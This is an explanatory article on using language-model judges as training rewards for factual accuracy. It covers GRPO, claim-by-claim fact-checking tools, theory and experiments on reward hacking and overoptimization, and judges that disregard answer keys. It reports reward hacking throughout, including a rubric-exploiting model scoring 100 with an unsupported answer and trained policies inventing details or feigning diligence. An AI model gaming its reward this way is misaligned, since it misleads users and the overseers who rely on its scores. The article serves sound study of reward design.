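# Using AI judges as the training reward for factual accuracy and other qualities that are hard to verify

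## How one language model grades another, and why truth is hard to grade

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into something people can use. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

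For arithmetic or computer code, a short program can supply the reward by comparing the result with a known solution or running the code. Most of what people ask of language models can't be checked this way. Such a program can't reliably judge whether a biography of a Tudor queen is accurate, let alone useful to the reader. Developers therefore use a language model, called the judge, which reads the prompt and the answer and returns a score.

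Using a language model as a grader in training is common practice. OpenAI offers "model graders" to customers who want to train a model by reinforcement learning. According to its developer documentation, the customer prompts a separate model to grade the outputs of the one being fine-tuned. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, describes combining program-checked rewards with a scheme in which the model evaluates its own outputs. According to Fireworks AI's *What DeepSeek V4 Says About Training Platforms*, DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, does something similar for tasks that are hard to verify, using the model being trained as the judge and training it to judge as well as to write.

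A judge's score is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the quality people want. Training pushes the score up even if the judge is wrong about that quality or its instructions leave part of it out. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality does not improve. This requires no intent to cheat, because training makes high-scoring answers more common regardless of why they scored well.

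### One training step

Many current systems train on scores with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced in 2024. DeepSeek still lists it in the post-training of its V4 models. GRPO has the policy answer the same prompt several times and compares the answers with one another.

Because generation is partly random, the policy can produce four different answers to the prompt "Who was Mary I of England?" The judge marks each out of ten, and an answer's advantage is its mark minus the average of the four. In the made-up example below, the first pair of columns is for a judge that marks all four answers correctly, and the second pair is for a judge that treats the invented claims in answer D as true.

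| Answer | Score | Advantage | Score, judge fooled by D | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full and correct | 8 | +3 | 8 | +1 |
| B: correct, a little thin | 6 | +1 | 6 | −1 |
| C: correct but vague | 5 | 0 | 5 | −2 |
| D: fluent, with invented facts | 1 | −4 | 9 | +2 |
| Group mean | 5 | | 7 | |

The procedure then adjusts the policy's internal weights using every token (a word or a piece of one) in each answer. Tokens from answers with a positive advantage become more probable in that context, and tokens from answers with a negative advantage become less probable. A cap limits how much any single step can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. The loop then repeats with new prompts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, compared with four in the table.

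Only the comparison within the group counts, so a judge that is equally generous to every answer does no harm. If every score in the first column were two points higher, the mean would also rise by two and the advantages would stay the same. But an error on one answer can change the advantages of the others. In the second case, the judge makes one mistake, about D, and D gets the strongest push upward. B contains nothing false and its score hasn't changed, but its advantage falls from +1 to −1, so the policy learns to write fewer answers like B.

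In the basic version of GRPO described in *DeepSeekMath*, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If answer A has one wrong date among thirty correct statements, the wrong date gets the same +3 as the correct statements. Training on many samples may correct this, since versions without the wrong date should score slightly higher, but only if the judge notices the error.

The original method also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of how widely they spread. In the table's first case, this turns A's +3 into about +1.2. Suppose the judge gives 7, 7, 7 and 7.4 on another prompt, a difference that could easily be noise. The division raises the last answer's advantage from 0.3 to 1.7, a bigger push than A got for being clearly the best of its group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this as a bias in GRPO, since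 questions whose scores barely differ get extra weight. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and keeps the subtraction shown in the table.

If every answer in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update equals the spread of scores within the group, so the model learns most from a prompt when half the answers pass. A judge that gives every answer full marks is therefore useless but not dangerous, unlike one that distinguishes between answers on the wrong grounds.

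### Where the score comes from

Training against a flawed measure of text predates chatbots. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces the practice to translation and summarization systems of the 2010s, which researchers rewarded for using the same words as a text they treated as correct. The systems learned to produce awkward language that scored well. Better measures of meaning reduced the problem, and researchers have since settled on several kinds of reward, each prone to different errors.

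A program that checks a result is the most rigid kind of grader. It compares a final number with the known solution, or runs code to see whether it does what it should. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program may contain bugs, and it checks only the result, but confident prose does not affect the grade it gives.

For general helpfulness, developers have long used a reward model trained on human preferences. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will like. Its score reflects accuracy only as far as the raters noticed it. Someone comparing two biographies in a couple of minutes will notice a clumsy paragraph much sooner than a wrong year of birth.

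A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions, such as "rate the accuracy of this answer from 1 to 10", and it needs no preference data. Without further help, it has to rely on what it learned in training. Developers can also give it a reference answer, and OpenAI's documentation includes a template that copies one from the dataset into the grader's instructions. This makes the task easier, at least in principle, because the judge only has to check whether the two answers agree, instead of checking whether the answer is true.

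A rubric divides a grade into separate criteria. For a question about a child's fever, it might award five points for a safe dose, four for saying when to see a doctor and one for plain language. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. In the usual arrangement, which *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the training code then combines the verdicts into one number, the reward. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) observes that rubrics are becoming reward functions. This extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks where no program could check whether an answer is correct. It also makes training depend heavily on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, and on the writer of the criteria, which is increasingly another language model.

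### Why factual accuracy is hard to score

None of these rewards fits a long factual answer well. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta's AI laboratory, argues that no program can verify such an answer consistently and precisely, and that a plain judge is prone to the same hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in fact) that it is supposed to catch.

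Truth is hard to grade partly because even a short answer can contain many claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems for biographies and had people split them into short statements, each containing one piece of information. The biographies averaged 110 to 155 words and 26 to 41 statements, depending on the system. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported statements, so even a single sentence often can't be graded as simply true or false. Having people check one biography cost about $4, and a training run needs scores for many thousands of answers.

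A judge that checks facts from memory can greatly overestimate accuracy. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT "True or False?" about each statement in model-written biographies, without giving it any documents. It judged 82% of the statements in InstructGPT's biographies true, while human checkers found support in Wikipedia for 42.5%. For ChatGPT's own biographies, the figures were 90% and 58%. When the researchers added retrieved Wikipedia passages to the question, the estimates fell to 48% and 65%, much closer to the human figures. For biographies by Perplexity, which searches the web, the estimate from memory was already close, at 75% against 71.5%. These were early models, and current ones know much more. Still, both large errors were overestimates, which are harmful in training because they reward the policy for inventing facts.

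Giving the judge the right document helps, but the judge still makes mistakes. Gehrmann gave a range of language models a news article and a summary and asked whether the article supported the summary. The models matched the human verdict 70% to 74% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did no better than the rest. A smaller model trained specifically for the task beat them. Some of the disagreement comes from the human labels, because the raters themselves agreed only 73% of the time. But the two strongest judges agreed with each other 89% of the time, while two judges of that accuracy with unrelated errors would agree about 60% of the time. They make many of the same mistakes, so adding a second judge protects against fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were unrelated.

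### Checking an answer claim by claim

Researchers responded by splitting the grading into smaller questions. The dominant tools are FActScore, SAFE (the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) and VeriScore. Each splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on each claim, and has a language model label the claim based on that evidence. The tools differ in what they count as a claim and where they search for evidence.

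FActScore, the earliest, works on biographies. A language model breaks the text into what Min and colleagues call atomic facts. For each fact, the tool retrieves passages from Wikipedia and puts them before the fact in a prompt. A language model then labels the fact true or false. The score is the share of facts labeled true. If the policy declines to answer a prompt, the tool leaves that prompt out of the average.

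SAFE extends the method to other subjects. After extracting claims, it replaces vague references ("his notable film credits") with names and checks whether each claim is relevant enough to verify. It then searches Google rather than Wikipedia. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that SAFE, like FActScore, extracts everything. Their examples of its output include "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". From a description of one museum, it extracted separate claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. This repetition is a bigger problem in a reward than in an evaluation, because a model can earn credit four times for one sentence.

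VeriScore tries to extract only checkable claims, so it skips opinions, advice and fiction. Its extractor processes the answer one sentence at a time, using neighboring sentences to resolve pronouns. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, and a language model decides whether the results, of which there are at most ten, support every part of it. For "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California", they must support the founder, the year and the place. In 360 comparisons, human raters preferred SAFE's list of claims to VeriScore's only 26 times.

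Checking claims this carefully is slow. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) counted the steps VeriScore takes to grade a typical answer of 14 sentences. It makes 14 calls to the extracting model, finds 23 claims, runs 23 searches, and makes 23 calls to the verifying model. These 60 operations take about 100 seconds. At that speed, scoring a group of 64 answers to a single question one after another would take nearly two hours. Their own tool extracts and labels the claims in a single pass and is 6.6 times faster. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80, so it approximates VeriScore, which is itself only a proxy for factual accuracy.

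These tools measure both factual precision and level of detail. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its factual precision is S divided by T and its detail level is S. The two measures are in tension, because the easiest way to avoid false claims is to make few claims. Min and colleagues warned from the start that their score measures only precision, so a model can raise it by writing less or by abstaining (declining to answer).

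SAFE and VeriScore therefore report a combined figure, F1@K. It sets a target of K supported claims, treats S/K (up to a maximum of 1) as recall, and takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either one is low. Three invented answers, with K at 20, show how the measures disagree:

| Answer | Claims (T) | Supported (S, detail level) | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
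| One safe sentence | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Full biography, some errors | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Long biography, half guesswork | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Ranking by precision puts the single sentence first, while ranking by detail level puts the guesswork first. F1@20 gives the order most readers would want, but someone has to choose K, here 20, and the choice changes the score. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 on SAFE's own test questions when K is 64 and 66.4 when K is 178.

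### Unsupported is not the same as false

"Supported" also means something narrower than "true". Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using the search results VeriScore had retrieved. The labelers judged 55% of the claims supported, 2.8% (nine claims) contradicted, and the other 42% inconclusive. Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague to verify, such as one that an unnamed review of sex differences in the effects of nicotine appeared in a certain journal in 2019. For others, no search result mentioned the relevant detail. Because contradictions were rare, the researchers merged them with the inconclusive cases under one label, "unsupported". In that sample, the evidence contradicted about one in sixteen unsupported claims.

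Counting unsupported claims as errors may be tolerable for ranking models, but as a reward it penalizes an obscure truth exactly as much as an invention. In an example from Min and colleagues, Perplexity's system wrote that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul*. Human annotators marked the claim as not supported. The Wikipedia page on Arbore does not mention it, but the page on *Românul* confirms it. A policy trained on such labels would presumably drift toward claims that a search engine can easily confirm. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of source used to check claims affected scores more than the choice of training method did.

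A response can also be accurate without being useful. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that answers every question by reciting the same Wikipedia article. Its answers would have near-perfect precision and a high level of detail, but they would be useless. Min and colleagues reproduce a subtler case, a biography of Mary I that has high precision. It mentions that she lost her place in the line of succession but leaves out how she regained it and became queen.

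### A misapplied criterion and a missing one

Answer D, with its invented facts, and the recited Wikipedia article were both bad answers that scored high, but the two failures need different fixes. For D, the scoring instructions rightly called for accuracy, but the judge misapplied that criterion. For the recited article, the checker assessed every claim correctly, but the score didn't measure whether the claims answered the question. Relevance was an omitted criterion, which is a quality that people care about but the reward does not score.

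You can usually tell whether a wrong score comes from the judge or from its instructions by asking what score an expert with unlimited time would give if they followed the same instructions exactly. If the expert's score would differ, the judge made an error, and a stronger model, an answer key or better evidence might fix it. If the expert would have to give the same score, a better judge won't help, and someone has to change the instructions.

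A rubric can lead a judge to score an unsupported answer above an honest one. *ImpossibleRubrics* describes a medical question that the supplied excerpts could not answer, because they reported no trials on preventing infection and gave no figure for the probability of preventing one. A model tasked with exploiting the rubric used a faulty inference to answer anyway, and the judge gave it 100 out of 100. An honest answer got 36. If the criteria themselves reward the unsupported conclusion, a more careful judge will still give it 100.

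It can be unclear whether a bad score comes from an error by the checker or a flaw in the criterion. For example, VeriScore may label a true claim unsupported because none of the ten search results mentions it. If the criterion was truth, the checker made an error that a better search would correct. If the criterion was support in those ten results, the checker applied it correctly, and the fix is to stop scoring "no evidence found" the same as "contradicted".

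## What optimisation does to a quality the reward leaves out

If a reward depends on completeness but not accuracy, training could raise accuracy, leave it unchanged or lower it. Economists first studied this problem in employment contracts, and much of the theory now applied to AI starts from their work.

### Paying for the part you can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents preferred a flat salary because they expected teachers to neglect what the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

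In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. A bonus on a measured task gets more of that task done. Its effect on the other tasks depends on whether they are substitutes or complements. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes the other harder, for example because both use the same hours, and complements if effort on one makes the other easier.

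Suppose a test measures basic skills perfectly and nothing measures thinking skills. The best bonus per unit of effort on basic skills is then

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. C₁₂ is how much harder work on thinking skills gets as work on basic skills increases, and C₂₂ is how much harder it gets as work on thinking skills itself increases. If both values are 1 and the tasks don't interact, the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is zero and the bonus should be 1, the full value of the measured work. If the tasks are partial substitutes with a ratio of 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5. If every hour on one task is an hour lost to the other, the ratio is 1 and the best bonus is zero, even though the test is perfect. If the tasks are complements with a ratio of −0.5, the bonus should be 1.5, more than the measured task is worth alone, because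 it also encourages the unmeasured one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely pay extra for finishing on time. The homeowner can measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail. In their model, any bonus for speed draws all of the contractor's attention to speed, and a job done with no care is worth nothing, so a fixed fee is best even when the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so they can safely reward punctuality.

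The fixed fee works only on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus. That assumption doesn't apply to a policy, but a policy does start reinforcement learning with whatever accuracy it acquired earlier. The nearest equivalent of a weak incentive is to stop training early or to keep the policy close to where it started.

### A worked example

Let c be the completeness of an answer and a its accuracy. Limits on length and knowledge keep c + a at or below 1. The reward depends only on c, but the answer's true value is √c + √a. Raising either quality therefore adds less value the higher that quality already is.

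| Stage | Completeness c (the reward) | Accuracy a | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.26 |
| Spare capacity used up | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.41 |
| Trading accuracy for reward | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.34 |
| Further along | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.26 |
| Maximum reward | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

At first, training raises true value, perhaps because the policy adds facts that it knew and had left out. Once c + a reaches 1, any further gain in completeness lowers accuracy, perhaps because the policy starts guessing. Raising the reward from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers true value by only 0.07, but raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers true value by 0.26. By the time the reward reaches 0.9, it has more than doubled, and true value is back where it began. Anyone who had tested this reward only up to 0.6 would have concluded that it worked.

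### Why the optimizer doesn't stop halfway

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. Their model has any number of attributes that people care about, and utility rises with each one. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can go together, and each attribute has a minimum value. The reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the optimizer raises the reward as high as the constraint allows.

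The paper's first theorem is that if this process converges, every unscored attribute ends at its floor. If an unscored attribute were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free resources that could raise a scored attribute, and therefore the reward, so the process would not have converged. This is why training in the worked example ends at (1, 0) instead of at the best point, (0.5, 0.5).

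The theorem doesn't prove that the end point is bad. Leaving a minor quality out of the reward may lose little value. If accuracy mattered a tenth as much in the example, with value equal to √c + 0.1√a, training would raise value from 0.70 to 1.00, and the best achievable would be 1.005.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which utility falls below any given level. First, pushing the attributes far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which usually follows if each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one unscored attribute must have a low enough floor. The worked example fails the second condition, because accuracy cannot fall below zero and value cannot fall below 1.00. An invented drug dose can be much worse than no answer, so accuracy in medicine may have a much lower floor.

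Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the reward was fixed and included only two of the four, total utility eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two were chosen. Under further assumptions, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that total utility can keep rising if the designers revise the reward repeatedly, scoring the attributes that matter most at each stage.

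The assumption that the policy optimises only the reward is also extreme. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), which restates Holmstrom and Milgrom for AI training, relaxes it. The policy in that paper behaves as if it gives some weight to the reward and some to what its designers want. If the two weights are equal in the worked example, the policy settles at (0.8, 0.2), with a value of 1.34.

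Wang and Huang prove that an optimized system puts less than the ideal amount into unscored qualities, and they call this a structural equilibrium, "not a correctable bug". An unscored quality can still improve during training. For example, if a policy's scored quality rose from 0.1 to 0.8 and its accuracy, which was unscored, rose from 0.1 to 0.2, accuracy would have doubled but would still be below the ideal. Many experiments compare a model with the same model before training, so they can find that an unscored quality improved without contradicting the proof.

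### What makes a proxy hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Applying this definition doesn't require predicting where training will end. The completeness reward is hackable because it ranks (0.8, 0.2) above (0.6, 0.4), while the true reward ranks (0.6, 0.4) higher.

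A proxy can leave out part of the true reward without being hackable. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room. It can give the same score to two policies that differ in true value, but it never scores the worse one higher.

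That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, earns 0.5 from both the proxy and the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on 40% of days earns less from the proxy (0.4) but more from the owner (1.4). Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that can act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a reward that leaves anything out will almost certainly be hackable in this sense.

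Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding standard. A reward is hackable if a bad path exists, even if training never takes it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition that compares the outcome with that of a base policy. By that definition, the policy in the worked example isn't hacking at (0.8, 0.2), because its answers are still better than before training. It starts to hack once the reward passes 0.9.

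### Errors in the measurement

So far the reward has measured completeness perfectly. Real reward models make mistakes, and training can amplify those too.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on this, run at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score. They did this either by training the policy with reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, in which the policy wrote n answers and they kept the one the proxy scored highest.

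They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original policy's. The gain in gold score, R, followed two curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score improves, and β how fast the improvement wears off. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score began to fall only after more optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward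 model.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the true score to answers drifting away from those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline, because they show that with ordinary independent noise the true score still rises, though by less than the proxy suggests.

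This curve has the same shape as the one in the worked example, and Gao and colleagues note that it closely resembles the curves of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. A true score that rises and then falls is therefore poor evidence of whether the cause is an omission or an error.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. It found that the gain grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The amount of data therefore soon limits the gain from further optimisation. At that point, doubling the useful divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million.

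*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) added the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs. The gold score leveled off instead of collapsing, but 41% to 66% of the proxy's gain did not appear in the gold score.

They also tested what happened to factual accuracy. Their gold models gave clearly lower scores to answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion, but the proxies had not learned to do so. The proxies' measurement error therefore amounted to leaving this quality out of the reward. The researchers trained small policies from the Qwen (Alibaba) and Llama (Meta) families against a proxy from each family. They then asked the policies ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

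| Policy | Proxy | Correct on factual questions | No answer given | Invented details of nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Correct answers became less common in all four cases, as the theory would suggest, but for different reasons. The Qwen proxy scored confident, specific answers higher, so the policies trained on it invented more details. Policies trained on the Llama proxy began explaining how to look the answer up, because that proxy scored answers higher when they looked diligent.

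Training barely changed one fault, the policies' tendency to adopt a user's wrong suggestion. The proxies neither penalised nor rewarded it. So leaving a quality out of the reward may not make it worse unless the reward also favours something that conflicts with it.

### When the unscored quality improves

The theorems assume that qualities compete in this way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's constraint makes every attribute compete with every other, and Wang and Huang's policy has a fixed budget to divide. Wang and Huang concede that an unscored quality can "free-ride" on a scored one if the same work improves both. In the worked example, suppose accuracy always equaled completeness because both came from knowing the subject. Maximizing completeness would then lead from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5), the best answer possible, even though the reward still ignored accuracy.

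Something like this happened with teachers, the case that Holmstrom and Milgrom started from. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports an experiment in India that paid teachers for their students' test results. Students in those schools also did better in subjects that carried no bonus, apparently because teaching one subject well helped with the others. They improved on conceptual questions as well as mechanical ones.

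Results from factory work were closer to the pessimistic prediction. In the experiment for *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity. Workers on a flat wage produced much more, but quality fell sharply. Those already paid by the piece produced slightly more with no effect on quality, perhaps because the bonus added little to their existing incentive. The researchers measured quality using inspectors the workers didn't know about, according to Hong and colleagues' 2018 version of the paper.

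Both outcomes occur in language models too. In Meta's experiment with rewarding true claims in long answers, an unrewarded quality improved. When a checklist was the reward, factual correctness fell. Whether there is a trade-off depends on the answers the model could write. If the highest-scoring ones are also accurate, training toward them will improve accuracy. If they are padded with guesses, accuracy will fall, provided training goes far enough to reach them.

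A theory with these two conditions risks being unfalsifiable, because if accuracy holds up, its defenders can say that there was no trade-off or not enough pressure. A fair test has to establish the trade-off before training, for example by sampling many answers from the starting policy and checking whether those with higher rewards are less accurate. If they are, and accuracy still holds up while training pushes the reward well beyond the range of those samples, that is evidence against the theory. A gain in accuracy is not evidence against it if the high-reward answers were already more accurate before training.

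A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that leaving accuracy out of the judge's criteria caused it, because a judge that misapplies its criteria can have the same effect. To tell these causes apart, researchers can repeat the training once with accuracy added to the criteria and once with the old criteria and a stronger judge. If the omission caused the fall, only the first change should prevent it.

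## Judges that trust their own memory over the answer key

Developers can test a judge before training a policy against it by giving it answers they already know to be right or wrong and counting its mistakes. On factual questions, judges make far fewer mistakes when they have a reference answer, or answer key. Without one, they often accept wrong answers to questions they couldn't have answered themselves. But many judges disregard the key when it contradicts what they learned in training.

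### Grading without a key

For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked the answers. Five of the models then served as judges. The researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly, so they could check whether this affected its grading.

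It made a large difference. The table shows how well four of the judges agreed with the humans when picking the correct answer from a pair. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | No key, judge had answered correctly | No key, judge had answered wrongly | Human-written key, judge had answered correctly | Human-written key, judge had answered wrongly |
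|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

With a key, the small Qwen model did at least as well as GPT-4o did without one. Having the judge write its own key was no substitute, because GPT-4o's agreement then rose to 0.86 on questions it could answer but fell to 0.16 on the rest. Judges were also more likely to pass a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, especially when they had no key or had written their own. This is a problem when a policy grades itself during training, because a policy that gets a fact wrong when answering will tend to get it wrong when judging too.

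These judges date from 2024, but later work supports the same conclusion. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found that judges tested in three languages tended to give wrong answers too much credit without an answer key. Adding the key reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with human judgments in the sample that people checked.

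Judges look more accurate on *RewardBench 2*, a common benchmark (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Its factuality portion has 475 prompts, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing scores 25%. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.5%. The best score among the leading models of mid-2025 was 87.2%, by a specialized judge built on Qwen 2.5 72B. But two language models labeled the answers, and the researchers kept only the answers on which both models agreed, with people spot-checking the results. An answer containing an error that language models generally miss could therefore be labeled accurate, and a judge that missed the error would get credit.

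Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, avoided this problem by calculating the answer key from 45,441 device records. The key covered 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median of some measurement was across many published devices. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. With the key, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right verdict 99.4% of the time. Without it, Claude was right 84.9% of the time, only 5.3 percentage points better than the 79.6% it would have scored by rejecting every answer. About 38% of the answers it accepted without the key were wrong.

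Giving the judge up to eight retrieved passages barely helped (86.1%), because so few passages can't confirm a statistic drawn from hundreds of articles. This result may not apply to judges that can run their own searches.

Two smaller judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, did little better than chance without the answer key. Both gave their highest marks to the system that answered from memory, which was right 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B passed 68% of that system's wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B passed 91%. A policy trained on those scores would learn to guess from memory instead of looking things up.

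These questions are harder than most to check from memory, so the test is hard for a judge without an answer key. But it resembles the situation that matters most in training, where the policy makes a specific claim and the judge has no way of knowing whether it is true. Replacing the judge with a person might not solve this. Hosking and colleagues reported in 2023 that human raters also penalize factual errors too lightly when the wording is confident.

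### Swapping the key

The obvious remedy is to give the judge an answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested whether judges follow a key that contradicts what they remember. They took about 3,450 questions from four datasets, gave each one a second, false key, and had GPT-4o write a full-sentence answer to match each key. Pairing each key with each answer gives four combinations, shown here for the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*.

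| Key | Answer being graded | Right verdict under the key |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

The judge needs no knowledge of the book. It only has to compare two names.

Lee and colleagues made the false keys in two main ways. In a random swap, they replaced the correct answer with one of the same type from another question in the dataset. For a question about the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. In a plausible swap, they used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, here another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. They kept a plausible swap only if none of their judges identified it as the right answer.

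The 13 judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. With the original keys, almost all of them graded well. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded correctly 98.5% of the time. After random swaps, its accuracy fell to 49.8%, about the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model with thinking, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 99.0% to 85.2%.

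Accuracy alone doesn't reveal what a policy would learn from these judges. For that, the useful comparison is how often each judge passes an answer that matches the swapped key and how often it passes the original answer, which now contradicts the key. These are the SciQ figures under random swaps:

| Judge | Accuracy | Passes the answer that matches the key | Passes the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
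| GPT-5 | 95% | 99% | 8% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 85% | 94% | 25% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 58% | 93% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 14% | 15% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 30% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 35% | 47% | 77% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, the original because it didn't match the key and the matching one because it was false. A policy trained on those verdicts would learn almost nothing, since both answers earn about the same reward. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B would do more damage because they passed the original answer more often than the matching one, so training would push the policy away from the key. The two thinking models mostly made the milder error of passing both answers.

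### Evidence that memory is the cause

Lee and colleagues looked for questions that a judge answered differently from the original key, and used the judge's answer as the swapped key. In tests on one of the four datasets, the drop in accuracy nearly disappeared. The judges could evidently follow an unfamiliar key, so the earlier failures weren't simply confusion about the task.

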